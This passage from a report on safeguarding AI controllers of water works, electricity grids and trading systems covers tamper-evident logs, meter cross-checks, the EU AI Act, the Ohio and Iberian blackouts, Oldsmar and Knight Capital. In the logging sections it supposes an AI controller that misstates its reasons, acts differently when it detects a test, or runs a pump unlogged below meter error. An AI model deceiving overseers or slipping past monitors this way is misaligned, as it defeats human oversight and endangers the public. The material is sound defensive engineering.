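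A log can also record wrong inputs. If a tank's level sensor sticks at six metres, the log will record six metres whatever the actual level is. A signature shows which device reported the value, but an inspector needs a second instrument to check whether the value was true.

The AI controller's stated reason needs even more caution. If the controller writes that it ran the pump because electricity was cheap, the log can prove that it gave this reason at 2 a.m., but not that the reason influenced the command. ASD's ACSC recommends monitoring for differences between what agents say they intend and what they do, and notes that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions.

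Engineers can test a stated reason by replaying the recorded inputs on a simulator with one change. For example, if the stated reason for running a pump was a low electricity price, they can raise the price in the replay. If the controller still runs the pump, the price was probably not the cause. They must repeat this many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Even then, a controller that detects the test may behave differently. The log should therefore label the reason as the AI controller's claim and keep it separate from the measurements.

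### Comparing commands with meters

Missing log entries are easier to find than false reasons in the log, because physical actions leave other traces. A pump moves water and uses electricity whether or not anyone records the command that started it. Staff can calculate what the logged commands should have done and compare the result with readings from a meter that neither the AI controller nor the gateway can alter. ASD's ACSC recommends a similar check, in which several independent monitoring systems compare agents' reports with system logs.

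Suppose the tank's pump moves 5 cubic metres a minute at 50% speed, and its flow meter is accurate to within 0.1 cubic metres a minute.

| Hour | Pump speed in the log | Expected volume (m³) | Metered volume (m³) | Difference (m³) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01:00–02:00 | 50% for 60 minutes | 300 | 297 | −3 |
| 02:00–03:00 | 50% for 30 minutes, then off | 150 | 152 | +2 |
| 03:00–04:00 | Off | 0 | 50 | +50 |
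| 04:00–05:00 | 40% for 60 minutes | 240 | 243 | +3 |

Between 03:00 and 04:00, the flow meter recorded 50 cubic metres that no logged command explains. The pump would move that much in ten minutes at 50% speed. A technician may have started it by hand, a command may have bypassed the gateway, or the flow meter may be faulty. If the pump's electricity meter also recorded ten minutes of use, the pump did run.

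Staff should make the comparison every hour rather than once a day. If the plant pumps 5,000 cubic metres a day, an extra 50 is only 1% of the daily total and could be mistaken for ordinary meter error. An hourly comparison could still miss 6 cubic metres, which is about 72 seconds of pumping. A disobedient AI controller that knew the meter's accuracy could therefore run the pump for a minute every hour without recording it.

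A counter in the PLC helps detect such small gaps because it counts every command, however little water the command moves. If the PLC has received 4,120 commands and the gateway has logged sending 4,118, two log entries are missing. The AI controller must not be able to reset the counter.

Some harmful commands have no immediate physical effect. Changing an alarm limit, for example, doesn't move any water, so staff have to find the change by comparing the equipment's settings with a trusted copy.

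### Keeping the log usable

The log's size depends mostly on how much of the AI's reasoning the plant keeps. At 120 commands an hour and 2 KB for each entry, the log grows by about 2 GB a year. If each entry also includes 200 KB of an agent's notes and sensor readings, the log grows by over 200 GB a year. ASD's ACSC warns that much of this material is repetitive and makes useful signals hard to find. The plant can store it separately and put only its hash in the log, which is enough to detect any later change to the material. Computing speed is unlikely to be a problem, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009.

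Device clocks drift apart. A clock that gains a second a day is a minute ahead after two months, and a pump may then appear to have responded before its command. The order of entries in the log does not depend on the clocks, so the gateway's commands stay in sequence. The witness can also add its own time to each checkpoint, which shows roughly when the entries before it were made. Drift matters more when staff compare records from different devices. If the flow meter's clock is two minutes behind the gateway's, up to 10 cubic metres will appear in the wrong hour, which is more than the meter's own error. The devices should record how far their clocks differ whenever they synchronise.

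A detailed log would also help an attacker, because it reveals the plant's limits, routines and weak points. Witnesses need only the checkpoints, which reveal the number of entries but not their content. Inclusion proofs reveal slightly more, since they contain the hash of a neighbouring entry. If that entry could only be one of 42 commands, an outsider could hash all 42 and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this. The cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey devised a method that stops an attacker who takes over the log machine from reading earlier entries.

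The plant should keep log entries for longer than the interval between its tests. If a yearly test finds that somebody has disabled a trip, investigators will need the log back to the previous test. Crosby and Wallach's design lets staff delete older entries under agreed rules and prove that they deleted nothing else.

A log is useful only if someone examines it. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering otherwise goes undetected, and at Buncefield the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking. Reading 2,880 daily entries at one minute each would take a person 48 hours, so software should check the hashes and compare commands with meter readings. A named person should have to explain every mismatch.

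That person should also read a random sample, because software will miss commands that are valid but strange. If one entry in 1,000 contains a problem that the reader would recognise, reading 100 a day gives a 95% chance of finding at least one within a month. A manager could test the whole process by having the pump run by hand for ten minutes without a log entry, while an operator watches the level. The manager would time how long it takes for somebody to ask about the missing entry.

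### Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but does not explicitly require the logs to be tamper-evident. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for certain remote biometric identification systems and not for infrastructure.

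*Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

Neither article specifies who should write the log, whether the AI system may edit it, or whether anyone outside the company should hold a checkpoint. An ordinary text file on the AI controller's server could arguably satisfy both. A regulator might object that an editable file lacks the "level of traceability" Article 12 requires, but the article ties that level to the system's purpose and sets no technical test.

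Even with tamper evidence, the articles would leave gaps. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. For the tank, this would mean recording the approver's name, what the approver's screen showed and how long the approver looked at it.

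The gateway's log may not count as the log the Act requires, because Article 12 concerns recording by the AI system and an independent gateway is deliberately outside that system. A plant with a high-risk AI controller may therefore need to keep two logs, the controller's own for the regulator and the gateway's for checking. Staff can compare them, and any command that appears in only one needs an explanation.

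## Electricity grids and water works

A water tank's pump can safely stay off for a while, but an electricity grid has no comparable safe state. Generation has to match demand from second to second, and a total shutdown is the accident that operators most want to prevent. A barrier can disconnect only part of the grid, and every disconnection shifts power onto the lines and generators that remain. Water works have more time and more storage, but they add chemicals that can harm people if the dose is wrong.

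### Barriers that act without the control room

A grid's fastest barriers are protective relays, which sit in substations and power stations. A relay on a power line measures current and voltage, and if they indicate a short circuit, it opens a circuit breaker in about a tenth of a second. The relay has its own connection to the line and runs on the substation's battery, so it still works if the control room loses its computers. Many modern relays are small computers, and engineers can change their settings over a network. Such a relay is independent of an AI controller only if the controller cannot change those settings.

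Relays also deal with a shortage of generation. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). Under-frequency load shedding then disconnects blocks of customers in stages, which keeps the supply going for everyone else. If a grid that supplies P megawatts loses ΔP megawatts of generation, its frequency, f, at first falls by roughly

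f × ΔP / (2 × H × P) hertz per second

where H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply the whole load.

Suppose a 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant (H) of five seconds is supplying 30,000 MW and loses 2,400 MW of generation. If no spare generation responds, the frequency falls by 0.4 hertz a second and reaches 49 hertz in 2.5 seconds. Relays then disconnect 1,500 MW of customers. The grid is still 900 MW short, so the frequency falls more slowly, reaching 48.8 hertz after another 1.3 seconds. The relays then disconnect another 1,500 MW, which leaves a surplus, and the frequency recovers. They have cut off a tenth of the customers in under four seconds, before an operator could have read the first alarm.

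Generator protection has a different purpose. It disconnects a generator when the voltage, frequency or speed could damage it. If a power station in the example disconnected itself at 49.2 hertz, it would deepen the shortage before the relays had disconnected any customers. Engineers therefore have to set generator protection to tolerate lower frequencies than the load-shedding scheme needs.

Load shedding is becoming less reliable. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes a five-year international trend in which these schemes disconnected less load than operators expected. Solar panels are one plausible reason. If the homes on a local power line use 10 MW and their panels produce 7 MW, disconnecting the line relieves the grid of only 3 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting the line makes the shortage 2 MW worse.

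According to EPRI, many grid operators used to check the available load once a year or less, but some now display it continuously. A machine-learning model could sensibly forecast this load. If the model also chose which lines the relays may disconnect, it would become part of the barrier, which would then need another safeguard against the model's mistakes.

### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada lost power. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy relied on software to alert them when a power line failed. The alarms stopped working and no one in the control room noticed, according to the official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. The alarms failed because of a programming error, not a virus or an attack (The Register, 2004).

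| Time | Event | FirstEnergy's operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortly after 14:14 | The alarm software fails | Do not notice |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | Dismiss a neighbouring utility's report of it |
| 14:54 | IT staff start work on the failed servers | Apparently hear nothing from them |
| 15:05 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects | Do not notice |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and disconnects | Do not notice |
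| 15:41 | The line from 14:27 disconnects for good | Learn of it from the neighbouring utility |
| 15:42 | The IT staff first hear that the alarms are not working | Report the problem themselves |

The relays on these lines worked. Each line had touched an overgrown tree, and disconnecting it cleared the short circuit. No line was above its emergency rating (the most it may carry for a limited time) when it failed, and the one that failed at 15:05 was at 44%. But each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The barrier that depended on people failed because they needed alarms to know when to act.

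The operators had other evidence. Their own eastern control centre, a nuclear power station, the neighbouring utility and two regional grid organisations all telephoned about possible problems. Some instruments also sent readings directly, bypassing the failed computer system. But a screen without alarms looks the same whether the grid is calm or the alarms are broken, and the operators trusted it, an example of automation bias. The inquiry, quoted in eWeek's *Blackouts Begin at Home*, said they "did not know that they were operating without alarms".

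MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability in the region, should have caught the problem from its own control room. It received a signal that equipment on the first of the three lines had opened, but its software did not register this as the loss of a line. Its tool for calculating the effects of such losses did not produce a usable result until 15:41. Although the two control rooms had separate staff and computers, neither could fully monitor the grid during the same 36 minutes.

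Northern Ohio had few automatic barriers against the August 2003 blackout. Some places had under-frequency load shedding, but the danger that afternoon came from overloaded lines and falling voltage. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, some other parts of North America had schemes for similar conditions that disconnected customers when the voltage fell too low.

NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and failures to act of the people and organisations responsible, rather than to the software or the trees. That is fair, since people should have trimmed the trees and told the control room about the servers. But a plant can also make such lapses less dangerous by ensuring that operators are alerted when an alarm system fails.

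When an AI system filters or summarises alarms, a summary that has stopped updating can look reassuring. A separate device could send a test alarm through the whole chain every five minutes and sound a horn if the test alarm did not reach the screen. With such a device, FirstEnergy's operators would have known about the alarm failure by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before the line loss at 15:05.

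### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Too little happened automatically in Ohio, but on 28 April 2025 automatic protection on the Iberian Peninsula acted faster than any operator could follow, and much of it made the situation worse. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, describes the resulting blackout as the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

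Reactive power moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Most renewable plants in Spain had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A solar park that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, and none after disconnecting. Each loss of generation therefore pushed the voltage up, even if it was already high.

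Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the 472-page final report in detail. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and the voltage began to rise. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which removed 355 MW of generation. The grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and another 928 MW across several provinces almost immediately after. Each disconnection raised the voltage and triggered more disconnections. In 78 seconds, Spain lost over 2.5 GW, about a tenth of its demand. By 12:33:24, the peninsula had lost its last link to the rest of Europe.

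Some of the protection had acted too early. Digital Substation, a trade site for protection engineers, reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with requirements. Some plants disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief voltage spike to pass. Some applied their thresholds to voltage measured away from the point where they joined the grid, a problem that Enlit, an energy trade publication, also describes. Rooftop solar panels disconnected too, and grid operators could neither see nor control them.

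Even perfect compliance with the rules would have left little safety margin. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its main transmission grid but required some generators to stay connected only up to that level. Spain could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them manually. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Operators had disconnected some of them shortly before, when the voltage was low.

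A barrier can be independent and reliable but wrong for the hazard. Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it was meant for a shortage of generation and the problem was high voltage. EPRI notes that, in general, disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power. Load shedding is better suited to events like the one in July 2021, when the Iberian Peninsula separated from the European grid for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but there was no major damage, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators.

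More spinning generators, which add inertia, would not have been enough either. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that the peninsula would have lost synchronism with Europe even with much higher inertia. The panel blamed many interacting factors, above all the failure to control voltage.

Both main accounts have possible conflicts of interest. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* shows that its 49-member panel included experts from the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators, although experts from two unaffected operators led it. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review. The two accounts nevertheless agree that voltage control was inadequate and that overvoltage protection spread the disconnections.

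Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid on their own failed, so operators had to energise them from neighbouring areas. Some local grid companies and power stations also lost voice communications. The panel recommends realistic restart tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communication that does not depend on public telephone networks.

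### Coordination without a shared controller

Together, the two blackouts, neither caused by AI, show that a grid with an AI controller needs barriers that work without the controller and do not work against each other. These requirements can seem to conflict, because devices usually coordinate by exchanging messages, which creates a shared dependency.

Engineers can avoid the conflict by coordinating the settings in advance, so that the solar parks and the reactors don't need to exchange messages. Suppose ten solar parks are set to disconnect instantly at 435 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1 kV. If the voltage reaches 435 kV, all ten disconnect and raise it to 445 kV. Now suppose the parks can safely tolerate 440 kV for two seconds, so engineers set them to stay connected that long, and they set local devices to connect enough reactors within one second to lower the voltage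 by 5 kV. The voltage then drops to 430 kV before any park disconnects.

EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 during which 35 devices for controlling reactive power switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too high and too low, but the automatic switching helped prevent a collapse. France uses automatic switching on about half of these devices.

If a relay delays disconnection, high voltage can damage the equipment that stays connected. The owner of a solar park pays for a broken transformer, but others bear most of the losses from a blackout, so the owner may prefer a relay that disconnects the park too soon. A regulator or grid operator therefore has to check the relay settings. The panel recommends such checks and wants operators to investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before the same fault contributes to a blackout.

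The advice for chemical plants was that AI may add an extra trip as long as it cannot block the ordinary one. This needs more care on a grid, because false trips at many solar parks could black out a country, whereas a false trip at a water tank stops one pump. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by a committee of protection engineers, includes neural networks that detect high-impedance faults, such as a broken line lying on dry ground, which may draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect. Such a neural network could save lives, but engineers should limit how many lines it can disconnect before a person has to confirm.

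The command gateway also needs to limit the combined change across a region, for example to 200 MW a minute, because limits on individual commands are not enough. Suppose an AI controller manages 40 batteries and may change each one's output by 50 MW at a time. If it raised or lowered them all at once, the grid would gain or lose 2,000 MW, almost exactly the total of the disconnections in Granada, Badajoz and the other provinces.

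Disconnecting the AI controller could cause the same shock. If all 40 batteries dropped to zero output when they lost contact with it, the grid would lose up to 2,000 MW at once. A better fallback controller would hold each battery at its last output, keep controlling the local voltage, and reduce the output over ten minutes. If the dangerous command had set that last output, local frequency and voltage limits would have to override the hold.

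### What AI does in grid control rooms

Grid operators describe AI mainly as a source of advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the operator of most of the Texas grid, lists uses for AI in planning and operations. In the control room, machine learning provides forecasts, real-time information and recommendations to operators, who make the decisions.

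PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states, has experimented with several uses of AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI has enormous potential, but that the industry will take time to realise it fully. The paper sets out five needs that companies must meet before they can successfully deploy and sustain AI.

NERC has also been broadly positive. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted to the US Department of Energy, concentrates on how AI could support reliability while the grid changes rapidly. This emphasis is unsurprising because the department had asked how AI could improve the grid, and it does not amount to support for handing control to AI. NERC's policies at the time of the 2003 blackout gave human operators the authority and responsibility to take emergency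 action, including disconnecting customers. An AI adviser does not relieve them of that responsibility.

Even an adviser can do harm if it considers only part of the problem. Half an hour before the Iberian blackout, power began to oscillate across the grid. Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected power lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. An AI adviser trained to stop oscillations might recommend the same steps. Before approving them, the operator should also see their effect on voltage, as predicted by a grid model that the AI system did not supply.

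Control rooms typically run that check, a simulation of possible failures, every five or ten minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers it. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout, and warns that rapid switching can outpace the simulations. An AI controller that changed the grid every minute could make five changes between checks. The gateway should therefore hold each major change until a simulation has included the previous one, except for emergency actions that engineers have approved in advance.

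Operators also need clear permission to overrule a cheaper plan. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, Spanish grid operators discussed a shortage of generators able to control voltage in the south. They said the market's order of preference, which puts cheaper generators first, was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether the operators believed they could depart from that order. An AI adviser that minimises cost could add to the pressure to follow the cheaper plan, so the operating rules should specify in advance when safety takes priority over its recommendation.

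### Sizing a chlorine pump

Water works can often build a limit into the equipment itself. Suppose a plant treats 417 cubic metres of water an hour, about 10,000 a day, and disinfects it with sodium hypochlorite that contains 125 grams of chlorine per litre. The dose is

dose = pump rate × chlorine strength / water flow

With a dosing pump that can deliver at most 10 litres an hour, the highest possible dose is

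10 × 125 / 417 = 3 grams per cubic metre

or 3 mg per litre. A pump that can deliver 100 litres an hour could reach 30 mg per litre. For comparison, the World Health Organization's guideline value for chlorine in drinking water is 5 mg per litre. An AI controller can ask the small pump for any dose it likes, but the pump cannot exceed 3 mg per litre at normal flow.

The small pump supplies enough chlorine for the plant in normal conditions. A dose of 1 mg per litre takes 3.3 litres an hour, a third of the pump's capacity. If polluted water sometimes needs more than 3 mg per litre, the owner can install a second small pump that only somebody at the site can switch on.

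The protection weakens when less water flows. If the flow drops to a quarter of normal, about 104 cubic metres an hour, and the small dosing pump runs at full speed, the dose rises to 12 mg per litre. This could happen if three of the plant's four water pumps stopped and the AI controller kept using an old flow reading, so the plant still needs a flow interlock. This is a switch in the water pipe, wired to the dosing pump's power supply. To keep the dose below 4 mg per litre, it must stop the dosing pump whenever the flow is below 1,250 / 4 = 313 cubic metres an hour, about 75% of normal.

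This interlock would stop disinfection every night at a plant that reduces its flow overnight. The owner could install a smaller dosing pump for those hours. At a quarter of the normal flow, a pump limited to 2.5 litres an hour would again keep the dose to at most 3 mg per litre.

Stopping the chlorine alone is unsafe because untreated water may carry disease. The interlock should also stop water from leaving the treatment plant, while customers draw on treated water in storage. A tank with 5,000 cubic metres lasts 12 hours at the normal rate. The plant must also stop the outflow if the AI controller sets the dose too low, which neither the small pump nor the flow switch can prevent. A separate chlorine analyser can detect a low dose and close the outlet, and staff can check the analyser with a hand-held test kit.

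The size of the chemical tank also limits how much chlorine can enter the water. A 100-litre tank of this hypochlorite holds 12.5 kg of chlorine, slightly more than a day's supply at 1 mg per litre. Even if the large pump emptied it into the storage tank, it would add only 2.5 mg per litre to 5,000 cubic metres of well-mixed water. Real tanks do not mix perfectly, so some customers could get much more. If the dosing pump instead drew directly from a 5,000-litre delivery tank, it could add 50 times as much chlorine.

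### Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reportedly saw the cursor move across the screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, makes water less acidic but is caustic in large amounts. The operator quickly changed the setting back. The county sheriff announced that somebody had broken in through remote-access software. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and that other checks would have detected the change first.

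The reported Oldsmar intrusion is now in doubt. In 2023, the city's former manager called the case a "non-event" and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the change. Oldsmar is therefore weak evidence about attackers, although people often cite it as a successful hack.

The control system accepted a setting 111 times the normal one. The engineering problem is the same whether an intruder or an employee entered it, and an AI controller with the same access could have done so too. A gateway could have rejected the value. Even if the gateway had failed, a dosing pump sized for at most twice the normal dose would have limited the result to 200 parts per million. The operator's quick response helped, but it depended on somebody looking at the right screen.

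### AI at the treatment plant

Water companies use machine learning to find leaks, predict demand, plan maintenance and run pumps when electricity is cheap. In water treatment, models can estimate the right dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can remove them. Many of these tools only advise staff, but some commercial systems directly adjust pumps or the air supply in wastewater treatment. How much control a tool has matters more than which type of model it uses, because a wrong dose can reach every customer, while a wrong leak warning wastes a few hours of a technician's time.

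Coagulant dosing is useful to automate but hard to check. The right dose depends on the river water, which can change within hours during a storm. A model trained without data from such a storm could recommend far too little. More particles would then pass through the filters, possibly including *Cryptosporidium*. This parasite survives normal chlorine treatment, so chlorine is not an independent backup for this failure.

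A better barrier is an instrument after each filter that measures cloudiness and closes the outlet when the water is too cloudy. It measures the filtered water directly, so it does not depend on the model's estimate of the river water. Staff can also test different doses in jars of river water to find which clears it best, as operators did long before AI. The gateway could keep the model's dose close to the best dose from the latest jar test and require a new test during a storm.

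Small utilities have fewer people to do this. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people. A single operator may look after several plants and leave them unattended at night. If the operator takes ten minutes to respond to a phone alarm and 40 to drive to the plant, a dosing error continues for 50 minutes. At a quarter of the normal flow, about 87 cubic metres of water would get the wrong dose in that time.

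A small utility should first spend its money on barriers that need neither a programmer nor a person on site, such as a small dosing pump, a flow switch and an outlet valve that closes automatically. Remote supervision by a larger company could help with other barriers, but many small plants would then share the same network, staff and software, so the company should install updates in one town at a time.

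### How the sectors compare

| | Electricity grid | Water works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to harm | Often seconds | Usually minutes to hours, but seconds for a pressure surge |
| Storage | Small compared with demand | Often several hours of treated water |
| Staffing | Main control rooms staffed day and night | Small plants often unattended |
| Manual operation | People can switch equipment and restart the grid, but cannot balance it second by second | People can run pumps, set doses and test the water, if enough of them are available |
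| Safe state | None for the whole grid | Stop the plant's output until storage runs low |

On a grid, automatic barriers have to provide most of the immediate protection, and people are more useful for planning ahead and restoring power. At a water works, a person can be an effective barrier against many hazards if they get the alarm and can reach the plant before the stored water runs out.

An AI controller that closed a water valve too fast could cause a pressure surge that burst the pipe before anyone noticed. In a pipe where pressure waves travel at 1,000 metres a second, suddenly stopping water that flows at one metre a second raises the pressure by about 10 bar, enough to burst some pipes. If the pipe is two kilometres long, a stop within about four seconds counts as sudden. A gearbox that takes several minutes to close the valve prevents such a surge without any software.

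The sectors also depend on each other. A water company with 12 hours of storage and no generator would have run dry in the parts of Spain where the Iberian blackout lasted 16 hours. The blackout also disrupted telecommunications, so a single failure could cut off a water works' electricity, its cloud-based AI controller and its phone link to the operator. To prepare, staff should practise running the plant with all three switched off at once, using a generator and radios they have already tested.

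## Financial markets and payments

Trading software has no physical limit comparable to a small dosing pump, which restricts how much chlorine any controller can add to water. The software can send thousands of orders a second, each committing money, so the limits have to come from other software and from law. Regulators made such limits compulsory years before AI agents arrived.

### The limits that law requires

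In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to an exchange. As the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains, the broker's controls must block an order before it reaches the market if its price or size looks wrong or it seems to be a duplicate. They must also block orders that would push a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. SEC guidance adds that surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades.

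The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the official notice of the rule, requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own trading. According to the National Law Review, a broker may use another company's risk software, but it must keep exclusive control and cannot rely only on the vendor's assurances about how the software works. *Market Access*, a page from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, describes firms that fell short by relying on vendors' tools without understanding them or by letting a trading platform set their capital limits. Some firms were not sure what their limits were.

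The rule separates the broker from its customers, but does not necessarily separate the limits from an AI controller. If the broker runs the AI itself, the rule allows it to control both the AI and the limits. The rule does not explicitly require separate computers, logins or data for the two, so the broker has to add that separation itself.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific about how firms must control trading algorithms. Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on, like a trip with a manual reset. Article 12 requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. To use it selectively,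 the firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order, according to the recitals.

Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and either the firm's risk management staff or an independent risk control function to monitor it in real time. The independent function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds. The same wrong figure could still mislead both monitors, so Article 17 requires the firm to compare its own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and clearing members, in real time if they supply the records that quickly. This is the same check as comparing a pump's command log with a separate flow meter.

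### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a year after the US rule took effect, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software installation. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The software was not AI, but an AI controller with the same access could have done the same damage.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. Nobody noticed, because Knight did not require a second person to check. The missed server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once activated it. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without testing Power Peg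 again.

When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept buying and selling long after those orders were filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded them as filled, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each of those minutes.

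Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The main risk display had no automatic alarm and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from.

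Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the old Power Peg code ran on those servers too. According to the SEC, Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A way to halt trading before staff understood the fault would have helped more than a correct diagnosis half an hour later.

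Knight's compliance staff had earlier concluded that the firm met the market access rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so they did not discover that the router lacked one. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data for live prices, but it fixed only that problem. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 losses. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

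### What a $2 million limit would have capped

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but nothing enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion, a gross position of $6.65 billion. On average, the position grew by

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds = $2.5 million a second

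so it would have reached the limit in under a second. The loss was about 6.9% of the gross position. At that rate, a $2 million position would have cost about $140,000.

A real limit takes time to act, and the position keeps growing until it does. The table assumes steady growth and the same percentage loss throughout.

| Delay between reaching the limit and blocking orders | Gross position | Estimated loss |
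| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 5 seconds | $14 million | $1 million |
| 1 minute | $150 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $100 million |
| What happened: no automatic block | $6.65 billion | Over $460 million |

The estimates for short delays are probably too high, because a smaller position moves prices less and is cheaper to sell. Even so, they show why a person watching a screen could not have replaced an automatic block.

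The account also held positions from other sources, so a strict $2 million limit might have blocked legitimate orders. But even a $100 million limit would have been triggered after about 40 seconds and kept Knight's loss to around $7 million.

The limit also has to count unfilled orders already in the market. If 1,000 orders for $10,000 each are waiting when the limit blocks new ones, another $10 million of trades can go through. Knight's position limits ignored such orders. The check must also come after the router, because Knight's controls before the router received only 212 ordinary customer orders. A separate program that compared the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered could have caught the error almost at once.

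### Barriers outside the firm

An exchange can halt a firm's trading when the firm fails to do so itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have arrangements for managing volatility, checking orders, suspending a member's access and cancelling orders and trades. The exchange works from its own records, so a fault in the firm's software does not corrupt them. But it sees only its own market, so if a firm spreads $50 million of mistaken orders evenly over ten exchanges, each sees only $5 million.

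Clearing members have a wider view of a customer's trading. After a trade, a clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller and guarantees that each gets paid. Clearing members guarantee their customers' trades to the clearing house, so their own money is at risk if a customer's AI controller goes wrong. Many exchanges can send them a "drop copy", a live record of the customer's trades that does not pass through the customer's systems. A drop copy arrives after the trade, so it can limit a loss but cannot prevent the first part of it.

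The outermost barrier pauses trading for everyone. In the United States, a stock stops trading for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. Except late in the day, the whole stock market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes until the next day. These market-wide limits did not stop Knight, because it bought 80 stocks and sold 74 others and so did not push the whole market down.

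### What stopping cannot undo

A kill function cancels only unexecuted orders. When Knight Capital's router stopped, the firm still held $6.65 billion of positions. Its orders had raised the prices of the shares it was buying and lowered the prices of those it was selling, so it lost money on both as prices returned to normal. If prices moved back by 5% on average, the firm would have lost about $330 million from that alone.

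Stopping an AI controller halfway through a strategy can create a new risk. Suppose the controller buys $100 million of shares and plans to protect them by selling $100 million of index futures, contracts that earn the seller money when the share index falls. If staff stop it between the two steps, a 2% fall in the market costs the firm about $2 million. The fallback controller should therefore be able to reduce positions but not open new ones. The command gateway can enforce this by checking positions from the drop copy and refusing any order that would increase the firm's total risk.

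Payments are harder to reverse than trades.

| | Share trade | Instant payment in euros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to complete | Often a fraction of a second, with settlement a business day later in the US | At most 10 seconds |
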